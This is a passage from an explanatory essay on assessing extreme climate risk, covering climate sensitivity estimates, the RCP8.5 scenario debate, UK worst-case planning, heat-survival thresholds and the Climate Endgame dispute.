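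Her warning about model counts is sound, but it applies less to estimates based on measured warming or past climates. Publishing the estimate under several priors addresses much of the worry about which one to choose. Upper limits of 3.1, 5.0 and 6.3 °C, shown side by side, let readers see how little the evidence constrains the answer.

### Combining independent evidence

More evidence can reduce a strong dependence on the prior. Suppose researchers have three independent observations, each one-third as probable if sensitivity is 6 °C as if it is 3 °C. None is decisive alone, but together they are only 1/27 as probable under the higher value. Even somebody who began by favouring 6 °C would have to shift a long way towards 3 °C.

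In 2006, Annan and Hargreaves combined three estimates of climate sensitivity. RealClimate (2006), a blog by climate scientists, reported the ranges as 1 to 10 °C from 20th-century warming, 1.5 to 6 °C from the response to volcanic eruptions, and −0.6 to 6.1 °C from the last ice age. The combined 95% limits were 1.7 and 4.9 °C, a narrower range than any of the three inputs. The ice-age evidence did the most to rule out very high values.

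The fullest attempt came in 2020 from Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*. Annan and Hargreaves were among its 25 authors. To a good approximation, the calculation multiplies three terms:

p(λ | all evidence) ∝ p(λ | processes) × p(history | λ) × p(past climates | λ).

The first term combines a prior on each feedback with evidence from studies of the individual feedbacks, mainly satellite observations and detailed models of processes such as cloud formation. The second is the probability of the warming since the 19th century given each value of λ. The third is the corresponding probability for climates of the distant past, including the last ice age.

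All three lines of evidence are hard to reconcile with a sensitivity below 2 °C. The historical record constrains the upper end less well, because the oceans have not yet warmed in the pattern they would eventually reach, and the present pattern may be holding warming down. Warming so far could therefore have been modest even if sensitivity is high. The strongest evidence against values above 4.5 °C comes from the last ice age, when a very sensitive planet should have cooled more than Earth did.

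Sherwood and colleagues' baseline calculation gives a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C and a 5–95% range of 2.3 to 4.7 °C. They then tried other priors, including one uniform in S up to 20 °C, and allowed for uncertainties that are hard to quantify. The 66% range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C and the 5–95% range within 2.0 to 5.7 °C. The prior still affects the estimate, but much less than it did with one line of evidence.

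This calculation relies on judgement in several places. For each line of evidence, the team had to decide how much to widen the uncertainty to allow for unidentified errors, which they say can only be done subjectively. Making any one line too narrow would wrongly exclude values that the others allow. The multiplication also assumes that the lines are independent. However, the team used climate models to interpret all three, so a fault common to the models could push every term in the same direction. They examined this dependence separately, and also considered the effect of dismissing a whole line of evidence. They advise more caution about the 5–95% ranges than about the 66% ranges.

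Their S also differs slightly from the traditional quantity, which is the full equilibrium warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. They extrapolate S from the first 150 years after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, because that period is more relevant to the coming century. Long model runs suggest that the equilibrium value is about 6% higher than S on average, with an uncertainty of 20% either way. It could be substantially higher than S but is very unlikely to be substantially lower.

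The IPCC's 2021 report reached a similar answer less formally. It used expert judgement to combine evidence from feedback processes, the instrumental record, past climates, and statistical relationships across models between sensitivity and observable features of today's climate. It gave a best estimate of 3 °C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a "very likely" range (at least 90% probability) of 2 to 5 °C. The report placed less confidence in the 5 °C limit than in the others because the evidence could not rule out higher values. The previous report, in 2013, had given a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, the same range an American panel proposed in 1979.

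### Testing the 18% figure

A much-quoted number for the upper tail is higher than these ranges suggest. In 2022, the University of Cambridge press release *Climate Endgame* gave a "roughly 18%" chance that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause more than 4.5 °C of warming, and attributed the figure to the IPCC's 2021 report. The release, which is about a paper on catastrophic warming by Luke Kemp and colleagues, includes no calculation for it.

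The 18% figure is difficult to derive from the 2021 ranges. If the probability outside each range is split evenly between the two ends, the chance of a sensitivity above 4 °C is at most about 17%, and the chance of one above 5 °C is at most about 5%. Interpolating between them gives roughly a 9% chance of exceeding 4.5 °C. The same method applied to Sherwood and colleagues' baseline gives about 7%.

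The 18% figure fits the older IPCC reports much better. The likely ranges in the 2007 and 2013 reports both ended at 4.5 °C, which leaves about a 17% chance of a higher value if the remaining probability is split evenly between the two tails. Weitzman used roughly 15%. Sherwood and colleagues' least favourable robustness tests also allow about 17%, because their widest 66% range ends at 4.5 °C. A figure of 18% is therefore defensible as a pessimistic case, but it is about twice what the IPCC's 2021 assessment implies.

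### What the satellites add

Since 2000, satellites have continuously tracked the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the sunlight the planet absorbs and the energy it sends back to space. The imbalance has grown considerably, mainly because the Earth is reflecting less sunlight. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Gunnar Myhre and colleagues compared the trend from 2001 to 2023 with climate models. Models with low sensitivity, especially those below 2.5 °C, failed to reproduce the trend, which strengthens the case against the lower end of the sensitivity range.

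The upper end is harder to judge from the same data. If low clouds are thinning because the world is warmer, the cloud feedback is strong and sensitivity is higher than most estimates. But ships and power stations have also been emitting less sulphur, which leaves fewer of the particles that brighten clouds. That would darken the planet too, whatever the sensitivity. James Hansen and colleagues, also in 2025, attributed much of the darkening to cloud feedback and argued for a sensitivity of about 4.5 °C, close to the top of Sherwood and colleagues' 5–95% range. A record of little more than two decades, during which pollution changed a great deal, is weak evidence for moving the central estimate so far, but it is a reason not to treat the upper limit as settled.

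### How far the tail has shrunk

Sherwood and colleagues' baseline matches the feedback formula closely if g is normal with a mean of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.08. If that shape also holds further out, the chance of a sensitivity above 7 °C is about 0.4%, and above 10 °C about 0.05%. Weitzman's 2009 figures were 5% and 1%. The newer probabilities depend on g staying normal far from the centre, where there are no data to test that assumption, and the robustness tests allow a longer tail. Still, the estimates have fallen a lot since 2009, mainly because researchers learned more about feedbacks and past climates and combined evidence that earlier studies had treated separately.

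Climate sensitivity has a single true value, so each independent line of evidence can shrink the tail by ruling out some candidate values. This works only where such evidence exists, and without evidence from the ice ages, estimates of the upper tail would depend much more heavily on the prior. Research cannot shrink the tail for epidemics or wars in the same way, because much of that tail is chance variation.

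A thinner tail for sensitivity also reduces the effect of feedbacks that the definition leaves out. Adding Torn and Harte's 0.067 to the value of g at Sherwood and colleagues' 95th percentile raises that percentile from 4.7 to 6.4 °C. This increase is serious but far smaller than the one in Weitzman's calculation, from 10 to 22.6 °C, because g starts further from 1. Actual warming will also depend on how much carbon dioxide people emit, which studies of past climates cannot determine.

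## Scenario ranges and the choice of a worst case

Human carbon dioxide emissions in 2080 will depend on policies, prices and inventions that don't exist yet. *Probabilistic projections of baseline twenty-first century CO2 emissions* notes that there is no consensus on a probability distribution for them. Climate researchers therefore mostly work with scenarios, which are coherent descriptions of possible futures, and calculate the warming each would cause.

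### How researchers build a range

Researchers who build climate scenarios first choose the main drivers of emissions, such as population, economic growth, energy technology and climate policy. They then combine these into a consistent story. Integrated assessment models, which represent the economy, energy and land use together, convert the story into yearly emissions. Climate models then calculate the resulting warming.

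For its 2000 emissions scenarios, the IPCC started with stories, and six modelling teams then put them into numbers. According to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), the stories and the models compensate for each other's weaknesses. It is hard to tell whether a purely verbal story is consistent, or whether a set of stories spans the full uncertainty. Models enforce consistency, but they reflect their builders' biases and leave out whatever they cannot represent.

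Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, describe the seven pathways for the current round of coordinated climate modelling, which will inform the IPCC's next assessment. Full climate models take too much computing time to run on more than a small set of pathways. In the story behind the highest pathway, called High, governments abandon climate policy, nationalism and regional conflict turn countries inward, and renewable energy stops getting cheaper. The modellers found that a very different world, with fast growth and strong institutions, could produce similar emissions. They also found that the pathway uses considerably more fossil fuel than known reserves, which companies could extract at today's prices, but less than geological estimates of total resources.

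All seven pathways leave out the damage that climate change would do to farming, economies and ecosystems, so that researchers who study impacts can add it later without counting it twice. The High pathway therefore describes a world that keeps burning fossil fuels as if warming did no harm. In reality, climate damage might lower emissions by shrinking the economy, or keep them high by wrecking the cooperation needed to cut them.

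### With or without probabilities

The IPCC published its emissions scenarios in 2000 without probabilities, despite pressure to name a most likely one. The scenario team replied that naming one would mislead readers, partly because societies respond to forecasts. A widely believed forecast of high emissions, for example, might lead to policies that prevent them. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001 that without published probabilities, readers would supply their own, usually with less knowledge than the team had.

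Van Vuuren and colleagues also decline to give probabilities, because the available methods require judgements that many of their peers do not share. But they require every pathway to be plausible, which they define as having a non-negligible likelihood, and they expect the highest and lowest pathways to be less likely than those in between. These are probability judgements without numbers, and Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that plausibility is subjective.

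The alternative is to assign probabilities. In *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*, Sarofim, Smith and colleagues (2024) started from 10,000 equally probable emissions pathways that the research institute Resources for the Future had built largely from expert judgement. They ran each one through a simple climate model with 1,001 different settings. Median warming in 2100 was 2.8 °C, with a 5–95% range of 1.7 to 4.2 °C. Another team's statistical method gives a very similar 95th percentile for emissions in 2100, but a median almost twice as high. The probabilities therefore depend a good deal on the method, and Sarofim and colleagues advise some scepticism about the tails, but stating the probabilities lets critics see exactly what to dispute.

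### How the weights drive the answer

Suppose that the chance of passing 4 °C by 2100 is 0 on a low emissions pathway, 2% on a middle one and 60% on a high one. These are invented figures. The overall chance is the sum of each pathway's weight times its own chance, where a weight is the probability that the world follows roughly that pathway:

P(above 4 °C) = (w_low × 0) + (w_middle × 0.02) + (w_high × 0.60).

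| Weights (low, middle, high) | Chance of passing 4 °C | Share of that chance from the high pathway |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 70%, 10% | 7.4% | 81% |
| 20%, 78%, 2% | 2.8% | 43% |
| 20%, 80%, 0 | 1.6% | 0 |
| One-third each | 20.7% | 97% |

Moving eight percentage points of weight from the high to the middle pathway cuts the estimate by more than half, even though the assumptions about the climate are the same. An assessor who publishes the three pathways without weights leaves readers to supply their own. A reader who treats the three lines on a chart as equally likely is using the weights in the last row of the table, and one who dismisses the top line as alarmist is using those in the row above.

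The weights also determine which other uncertainties matter. Suppose new research doubled the estimated chance of passing 4 °C on the middle pathway, from 2% to 4%. The total chance would rise by about a fifth, from 7.4% to 8.8%, if the high pathway had a 10% weight, but by more than half, from 2.8% to 4.3%, if it had a 2% weight. As very high emissions become less likely, a larger share of the remaining risk comes from the upper tail of climate sensitivity.

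### The dispute over the highest pathway

The IPCC's 2013 and 2014 reports used four pathways, each named after its radiative forcing in 2100, which is the extra energy the climate system gains, in watts per square metre. The highest, RCP8.5, has somewhat more than twice the forcing of a doubling of carbon dioxide. The 2021 report used its successor, SSP5-8.5, which has about the same forcing but different socioeconomic assumptions.

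According to Skeptical Science, a website on climate research, RCP8.5 was meant to sit at the 90th percentile of published scenarios without new climate policy. This doesn't make its probability 10% because, as Sarofim and colleagues point out, nobody had designed those scenarios to be equally likely, so counting them measures what modellers chose to study.

Many researchers nevertheless treated RCP8.5 as the expected future. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, observed that a large share of recent impact studies focused on it and that people often called it "business as usual". The following year, he and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that the label was misleading. The pathway required roughly a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, while the policies of the time were expected to lead to about 3 °C of warming. In *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might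 Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought*, Hausfather told Inside Climate News that the old worst case made cutting emissions look harder than it was and could encourage defeatism.

The label seemed more plausible around 2010, when many researchers thought the world was heading for about 4 °C of warming by 2100. In Inside Climate News' *The Worst-Case Scenario for Global Warming Tracks Closely With Actual Emissions*, Pep Canadell of the Global Carbon Project recalled that China's coal boom had made the label seem accurate for a while. He and other critics believed that coal use had peaked in 2013. This was premature, as world coal use set new records from 2022 onwards, but it is still far from being on track for a fivefold increase.

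Some defenders of RCP8.5 pointed out that total emissions since 2005 had stayed close to it. This is a weak argument about 2100, because the pathways differ little in their early decades and diverge later. In the projections that Sarofim and colleagues used, carbon dioxide emissions in 2050 are six times as high at the 95th percentile as at the 5th.

The argument from feedbacks is much better. Earlier rounds of climate modelling mostly used a pathway's greenhouse gas concentrations rather than its emissions. Oceans, soils and forests now absorb about half of the carbon dioxide that people emit, but warming will probably make them less effective at absorbing it. Carbon Brief's *How carbon cycle feedbacks could make global warming worse* found that such feedbacks could add up to 25% to the warming in the IPCC's main projections. A world with fairly high emissions and strong feedbacks could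 therefore reach the concentrations of RCP8.5 without burning as much coal as that pathway assumes. Sarofim and colleagues calculated how much difference this makes.

| Pathway | Chance of exceeding its CO₂ emissions in 2100 | Chance of exceeding its nominal forcing in 2100 | The same by 2150 | The same by 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 | 0.03% | 0.5% | 7% | 20% |
| SSP3-7.0 | 1.2% | 7% | 22% | 32% |

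A forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre is about 18 times as likely as the emissions in RCP8.5, though still improbable this century. Including carbon from thawing permafrost, which the model omits, would raise the chance further. Sarofim and colleagues treated a high scenario as relevant to policy if its probability was at least 1%, and acknowledged that others might choose a different threshold. RCP8.5 meets theirs for 2150 but not for 2100.

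Researchers also need very hot scenarios, even if they are unlikely, because estimating the harm at a given level of warming requires model runs that reach it. In the E&E News article *Worst climate scenario probably won’t happen, scientists say*, climate scientist Robert Kopp called RCP8.5 very useful for learning how models simulate a world 5 °C warmer, since few runs continue past 2100.

None of this justifies calling RCP8.5 "business as usual". Researchers can use it to describe a world that is 4 or 5 °C warmer, as long as they don't rely on its dates for that warming. A town deciding how high to build a sea wall needs the dates too. Sarofim and colleagues suggest that such a town might be better served by a pathway with a forcing of 6 watts per square metre, which has a 25% chance of being exceeded by 2100, than by one with a 0.5% chance.

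About 15 years ago, the estimated chance of radiative forcing exceeding 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100 was above 10%. It has since fallen, mostly because cheaper technology and policy have led researchers to expect lower emissions. A high-end case that was reasonable in 2007 can therefore become a poor one as expectations change.

### Setting the new top pathway

Van Vuuren and colleagues now judge the emissions of SSP5-8.5 implausible, citing the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. They asked for a High pathway "as high as plausible" in its place. In the preliminary version of the new pathways, the highest emissions in 2100 are about a third above today's, and central estimates of warming across the seven pathways range from around 1.5 to almost 3.5 °C. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the consortium of modelling teams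 that produce such pathways, says warming on the High pathway could still exceed 4 °C by 2100.

The new round also answers much of the argument from feedbacks. Most models will calculate their own concentrations from emissions, so a model with a weak carbon sink will produce more warming from the same pathway. This seems better than assuming unrealistic coal use to stand in for a feedback. All the models will run to at least 2150, which partly answers the complaint about runs that stop in 2100. Sarofim and colleagues also asked for a scenario that reaches 8.5 watts per square metre, but the new round does not include one.

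*On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster) reports that the president of the United States took the change to mean that the United Nations was admitting its projections had been wrong. The IPCC had never offered RCP8.5 as a prediction, but people had called it "business as usual" for years, which made it easy to interpret the change that way.

### H++ and the limits of the physically possible

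British planners have also constructed worst cases deliberately. The UK Climate Projections of 2009 gave a 5–95% range of 21 to 68 cm for sea-level rise at London by 2095 under medium emissions. The scientists knew that their models represented ice-sheet flow poorly, so they added a separate scenario called H++, with a rise of 93 cm to 1.9 m around the UK by 2100. They based its upper end on how fast the sea rose during the last warm period between ice ages, about 125,000 years ago, and on estimates of how fast glaciers can flow. They thought the upper end very unlikely this century and attached no probability to it.

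An H++ scenario describes outcomes that the physical evidence cannot rule out, unlike the High emissions pathway, which is based on what governments and markets might do. Planners use H++ scenarios to test whether a design would fail badly or whether they could adapt it later. In its guidance, the Environment Agency, for instance, asks developers of nationally significant infrastructure to check their plans against 1.9 m of sea level rise.

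Experts still have to decide what the most extreme possible outcome is. The Thames Estuary 2100 project, which plans London's tidal defences, first used an extreme rise in water level of 4.2 m by 2100, including both sea level rise and storm surge. After further research, it lowered this by 1.5 m to 2.7 m, a large revision to a figure that people may take for a physical limit.

In 2015, Steven Wade and colleagues extended the approach to heatwaves, droughts, floods, windstorms and cold snaps for the government's climate advisers. They combined historical records, model runs, physical reasoning and expert judgement. In their extreme heatwave scenario, temperatures in London reach up to 48 °C late this century, almost 8 °C above the national record of 40.3 °C set in 2022.

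### The reasonable worst case

The UK National Risk Register is the public version of a classified government assessment of emergencies that could affect the country. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst case", the worst plausible form of the event, excluding highly unlikely variations. Since the 2023 edition, they have estimated the chance that this scenario will occur at least once in five years, or in two years if the cause is malicious. They score this likelihood from 1 (below 0.2%) to 5 (above 25%). They also score the scenario's impact from 1 to 5, based on seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic cost and loss of essential services.

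The pandemic scenario in the 2023 edition assumes that half the population falls ill and that 2.5% of those people die, which gives up to 840,000 deaths. Its likelihood is between 5 and 25% over five years. It receives the top score for deaths, as does any event that kills more than 1,000 people. Two entries can therefore receive the same score for deaths even if one would kill several hundred times as many people as the other.

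Excluding highly unlikely variations matters most when the tail is fat. If planners ignored every loss with less than a 0.2% chance of occurring in five years, or about 0.04% a year, they would omit 0.35% of the expected loss from the first section's exponential hazard and 7.4% from its Pareto hazard. The register's instructions do not set the cut-off at 0.2%, and officials have considerable freedom to interpret "highly unlikely" differently.

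In 2021 the government asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method, and the academy published its lessons in *Building Resilience* (2023). It criticised the reliance on one scenario per risk, because organisations prepare for that scenario and their plans may be useless in a slightly different emergency. It wanted a range of scenarios for each risk and more attention to how risks interact. It thought the assessment's time horizon, then two years, was too short. It also doubted that anyone could estimate the likelihood of rare events well enough to rank them by it, and proposed giving more weight to severity and to how well prepared the country is.

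The government adopted part of this. It lengthened the period for non-malicious risks to five years, added variations to many entries, and moved slow-building dangers such as climate change and AI into a separate analysis. It kept the likelihood scores, which is defensible because a ministry with a limited budget has to compare risks as different as a flood and a pandemic. But a score from 1 to 5 does not show how weak the evidence is for some of the estimates.

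### Outside the range and between the cases

The UK's 2017 risk register shows how a list of worst cases can fail. It listed pandemic influenza with up to 750,000 deaths and emerging infectious diseases with up to 100. Covid-19 was an emerging infectious disease, and it killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. Planners had considered a death toll on that scale, but only for influenza. In 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on single reasonable worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios.

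The real future may fall outside even a wider range of scenarios, as Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge about theirs. Judgements of what is plausible have also changed from one IPCC report to the next. Labelling a scenario the "worst case" is therefore risky, because it can encourage people to treat anything worse as impossible.

Ranges also tend to miss chains of events, because each scenario usually covers a single hazard or pathway. Suppose a severe heatwave and a national power failure each have a 2% chance of occurring in a given summer. If they are independent, the chance of both is 0.04%. If a heatwave that severe has a 50% chance of bringing down the grid, the chance of both is 1%, or 25 times higher. A register that lists the two hazards separately would show the same 2% chances in both cases, and neither entry would describe a hospital without cooling during the heatwave.

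## Assessing the consequences of high warming

Emissions scenarios and estimates of climate sensitivity give a range of future temperatures, but not how those temperatures would affect harvests, coastlines or governments. To study this, researchers often assume a level of warming, such as 4 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, and examine its effects. They separately estimate how likely the world is to reach that level, and how soon.

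### Fixing the temperature

The two estimates combine in a sum over warming levels T:

P(harm) = Σ P(T) × P(harm | T).

A good example comes from *Climate Endgame* (2022), the paper by Luke Kemp and colleagues behind the University of Cambridge press release discussed earlier. It cites research by Michelle Tigchelaar and colleagues (2018) on the chance that the four largest maize exporters would all lose more than 10% of their production in the same year. That chance is 7% a year at 2 °C of warming and 86% at 4 °C, assuming that breeders do not make maize more tolerant of heat. (Kemp and colleagues call the four the top producers, but the original study is about exporters.)

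Suppose that warming in 2100 has a 90% chance of being 2 °C and a 10% chance of being 4 °C. The chance of such a harvest failure in that year is then 0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 86%, or about 15%, and more than half of it comes from the less likely 4 °C case. If a new energy forecast halved the chance of 4 °C, the total would fall to 11%. The main advantage of this method is that energy forecasts, which change every few years, can be updated without redoing the crop research, since the effect of heat on maize stays the same.

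The method works less well for slow processes. King, Schrag and colleagues, in *Climate Change: A Risk Assessment* (2015), estimated that a sustained 2 °C of warming might eventually raise the sea by 10 to 15 m, but they could not say whether this would take hundreds of years or thousands. Sea level at 2 °C therefore has no single value. Harms that depend on how people live also have no single value at a given temperature, because a world that reaches 3 °C in 2070 will have different cities, crops and incomes from one that reaches it in 2150, and will have had less time to adapt.

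### Starting from the harm

King and colleagues reversed the usual order of work by first asking what people would want to avoid, then how likely it was and how that likelihood would change over time. Specialists in the affected system, such as doctors or crop scientists, defined a threshold at which the harm becomes intolerable. Climate scientists then estimated the chance of crossing it.

They measured heat by wet-bulb globe temperature, which combines temperature, humidity, wind and sunshine. They set the limit for daytime survival at 40 °C on this scale, which they estimated would raise the core temperature of an average person resting in the shade to 42 °C within four hours. They set lower limits for work and sport, and estimated how many people in northern India, south-eastern China and the south-eastern United States would live in places that crossed each limit.

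| Limit | Wet-bulb globe temperature | Share of people living where conditions cross the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive sport | Average of 28 °C or more over three months | About 40% in northern India at 1 °C of warming; 80–90% there and in the south-eastern US at 4 °C |
| Medium or heavy work | Average daily maximum of 36 °C or more for a month | About 30% in northern India at 4 °C; 80–100% in all three regions at 7–8 °C |
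| Survival at rest in the shade | Maximum of 40 °C or more on a tenth of days in the hottest month | None until warming exceeds 4 °C; from 50% in south-eastern China to 80% in northern India at 6 °C |

The table gives warming relative to 1980–2009; adding about 0.6 °C gives warming relative to pre-industrial levels. King and colleagues call the shares "probabilities", meaning the chance that a person in the region would face such conditions without air conditioning.

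*Telling the boiling frog what he needs to know*, a 2019 paper by the project's manager, Sharpe, sets out the general argument. It points out that a climate risk has three variables (probability, impact and time) and that an analyst can explore two of them fully only by holding the third constant. Holding the year at 2100 hides anything worse that comes later, and holding the probability at, say, 50% hides larger harms that are less likely. Both choices are arbitrary, but holding the impact constant can be less so, because some impacts mark a real discontinuity, such as the collapse of a building or the death of a worker. Engineers and safety regulators already set their standards around these. A frog in a slowly heating pot would learn more from a graph of its chance of boiling to death over time than from a forecast that the water will be 2 °C warmer in five minutes.

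Sharpe found that about 26 figures in the IPCC's 2014 report on impacts plotted impact over time, while only four plotted the probability of an impact over time. Just two of those four used a threshold with a clear physical meaning, and both were about corals.

A graph of probability over time still depends on the emissions pathway it assumes. In King and colleagues' steepest curve, the chance of more than 7 °C of warming passes 50% during the 22nd century and peaks at around 65%. That curve assumes RCP8.5, an emissions pathway that researchers now consider implausible. On the two middle pathways, the chances of passing even 4 °C by 2150 were about 50% and 20%. Unless somebody also estimates how likely each pathway is, the steepest curve only shows how the risk would grow if emissions followed RCP8.5.

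The thresholds for dangerous heat also differ between studies. Sherwood and Huber (2010) proposed heat stress as a benchmark because physical laws constrain it relatively well. Once the wet-bulb temperature, which reflects both heat and humidity, passes 35 °C, the body cannot shed heat. They estimated that small areas would first reach this limit at about 7 °C above recent temperatures. More recent work uses lower limits. Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Huge Areas May Face Possibly Fatal Heat Waves if Warming Continues* describes a study that counts heat as "unsurvivable" if it raises core temperature to 42 °C within six hours, and as "uncompensable" if core temperature rises uncontrollably. Between 1994 and 2023, heat passed the uncompensable limit on about 2% of the world's land for adults under 60, and on more than 20% for older adults.

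Tom Matthews, who led the study, says in European Scientist's *Climate change is causing more parts of the planet to be too hot* that unsurvivable heat is likely to emerge even for younger adults at 2 °C of warming. King and colleagues had estimated that their own survival limit would be passed only above 4 °C. The estimates differ partly because King and colleagues required about three such days in the hottest month, while the newer study includes brief episodes. Sharpe accepts that experts have to judge how long is too long, and that many thresholds apply only to one place, which makes a global total hard to calculate. Even so, starting from a disputed threshold for lethal heat seems better than starting from an arbitrary date.

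### Sea level and the use of storylines

Scientists understand the physics of some harms too poorly to give a probability they trust. For sea level, the IPCC's 2021 report handled this by publishing two ranges. Its main projection included only processes in which the IPCC had at least medium confidence. Under the very high emissions of SSP5-8.5, this projection gave a likely rise of 0.6 to 1.0 m by 2100 and 1.0 to 1.9 m by 2150, compared with 1995–2014.

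The IPCC's second range for sea-level rise added ice-sheet processes in which it had low confidence, including marine ice-cliff instability. Floating ice shelves hold back many Antarctic glaciers, and if warming destroys a shelf, it may leave a cliff of ice so tall that it collapses under its own weight. The collapse could expose a taller cliff behind it, and the process could continue inland. The IPCC drew on a model that includes this process and on a structured elicitation of ice-sheet experts. The upper end of the range rose to 1.6 m by 2100 and 4.8 m by 2150, while the lower end stayed the same. In its summary for policymakers, the IPCC said it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 m by 2100.

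This is a sensible compromise. Leaving out the uncertain processes would have implied that they contribute nothing, and merging them into the main range would have implied more knowledge than anyone had. Later work supports the low-confidence label. In 2024, Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues simulated the Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica after the loss of its ice shelf and did not find runaway cliff collapse this century, although the glacier still retreated in their models.

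The IPCC also described the high-end case as a storyline, a physically consistent account of how events could unfold. Researchers study a storyline without first giving it a probability. In this one, Antarctic ice shelves break up earlier than expected, instabilities begin in many places around the continent, and Greenland loses ice faster than models project. Coastal planners who know this sequence can watch for its early stages, which they could not do if they knew only the upper limit of 1.6 m.

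Storylines can also preserve information that averaging removes. If half of a set of climate models project a much wetter monsoon and the other half a much drier one, their average shows almost no change, which none of the models projects. Two storylines, one wet and one dry, would be more useful to an irrigation authority than the average. WCRP and IPCC's *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (2026) reports that storylines have proven helpful when the likelihood of a large-scale change is unknown.

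A storyline helps to estimate P(harm | event) in the formula above, but not P(event). A government therefore cannot decide from a storyline alone how much to spend on preparing for the event compared with other dangers. Storylines can also mislead people, because each added detail makes a story less probable but often more convincing.

### Climate Endgame

Most studies of climate impacts examine a single harm, such as lost crops or flooded homes. *Climate Endgame*, by Kemp and colleagues, considers whether such harms could combine to cause worldwide collapse or even human extinction. It first defines its terms, because scientists and politicians had used "catastrophic" loosely.

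"Climate Endgame" defines extreme climate change as warming of 3 °C or more by 2100, partly because this is well above international targets and partly because impacts become much more uncertain at that level. It defines global catastrophic risk as the probability of losing 25% of the world's population, along with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades. It calls a 10% loss with similar disruption "global decimation". The paper uses 10% as a loss with historical precedent and 25% as one without, and describes both thresholds as partly arbitrary. With more than 8 billion people alive, a 25% loss means over 2 billion deaths, hundreds of times the threshold of several million used in some work on AI.

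The definitions keep temperature and catastrophe separate, since a fragile world could suffer a catastrophe at 2 °C while a resilient one might avoid one at 4 °C.

Their research agenda has four parts:

- the long-term states that the Earth could enter under extreme warming, including the irreversible loss of ice sheets;
- the routes from warming to mass illness and death, which they expect to run mainly through famine, extreme weather, conflict and diseases spread by insects and other carriers;
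- the fragility of societies, including the harm done by their own responses;
- an "integrated catastrophe assessment" that combines these with other dangers, for instance by testing models of trade or finance against a standard set of disasters.

The third part contains the paper's central idea, the risk cascade, in which one harm sets off others, as when a heatwave brings down a power grid. In a larger cascade, simultaneous harvest failures in several countries might lead governments to ban food exports. Prices would then rise in countries that import their food, and unrest there could weaken already struggling governments. Kemp and colleagues expect such a breakdown to start in particular regions and spread, and they compare it to the financial crisis of 2007–2008. They also describe latent risks, which are harmless until something else goes wrong. Societies in a hotter world might cope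 in normal times but be much less able to recover from a nuclear war.

"Climate Endgame" maps places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C to show where cascading crises might begin. Around 30 million people live in such places now, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. By 2070 the number would be about 2 billion under SSP3-7.0, a scenario with high emissions and rapid population growth. Many of these places are in states that were politically fragile in 2021. The map is useful for showing where people would be exposed to extreme heat, but it does not account for political change before 2070 or estimate the chance that any state will fail. The paper gives no probability for global collapse or extinction.

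### Whether researchers neglect high warming

Kemp and colleagues argue that climate science has concentrated on the milder outcomes. They cite two text-mining studies led by Florian Jehn. The first, which Kemp co-authored, found that IPCC reports mention warming of at least 3 °C less often than its likelihood would justify. The second found that the reports' focus has shifted over time towards 2 °C and below. A review of 2,143 papers on climate and health found that only 9% included a dedicated discussion of more extreme health impacts or of systemic risks such as famine and conflict. King and colleagues had earlier published a count of the warming levels mentioned in the summary of the IPCC's 2014 impacts report. Of the 68 mentions, 57 were of 2 °C or 4 °C, one was of 5 °C, and none were of anything higher.

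One explanation for the research focus on lower warming is that governments chose targets of 1.5 and 2 °C and wanted research on them. Another is professional caution. In a contribution to King and colleagues' report, the scientist Jay Gulledge wrote that researchers fear raising a false alarm more than missing a danger, while risk managers usually fear missing a danger more. As evidence, he noted that when scientists updated the IPCC's five broad "reasons for concern" in 2009, they found greater sensitivity to warming in all five.

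Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, replied that science already gives catastrophic scenarios much attention, since RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 make up roughly half of all scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on impacts. They also considered SSP3-7.0 implausible, and preferred SSP2-4.5, with 2.1 to 3.5 °C of warming by 2100, as a high-end case. They cited projected losses of about 2 to 15% of world economic output for that range, in a century when income per person should at least double in most countries. Finally, they warned that fear of catastrophe has done harm before, for example when predictions of overpopulation encouraged forced sterilisation and China's one-child policy.

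In a longer response of his own, *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, Pielke, one of the three, also disputes the idea that scientists should emphasise catastrophe to motivate political action. The original paper suggests that knowing the worst cases can compel action, and cites the effect of nuclear-winter research on disarmament. The hope of persuading people is a reason to check the evidence for a finding carefully, though it does not make the finding wrong.

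Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, answered that counting scenarios is a poor measure of attention to catastrophe. Burgess and colleagues show that researchers often use extreme emissions scenarios, and the text-mining studies suggest that they discuss high temperatures too little. These findings can both be right, because SSP5-8.5 reaches only about 2.4 °C by mid-century, so a study can use it without examining high warming. A study that does reach 4 °C may still report only the average change in wheat yields. Neither count measures how many people study the collapse of food systems or states, where the gap seems largest.

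The reply also points out that emissions below those of SSP5-8.5 could still cause high warming, and that catastrophe could occur at lower levels of warming. It lists five layers at which catastrophe could arise: emissions, the Earth's response, direct impacts, the fragility of societies, and how societies react. Even if each layer independently had a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe in at least one layer would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%.

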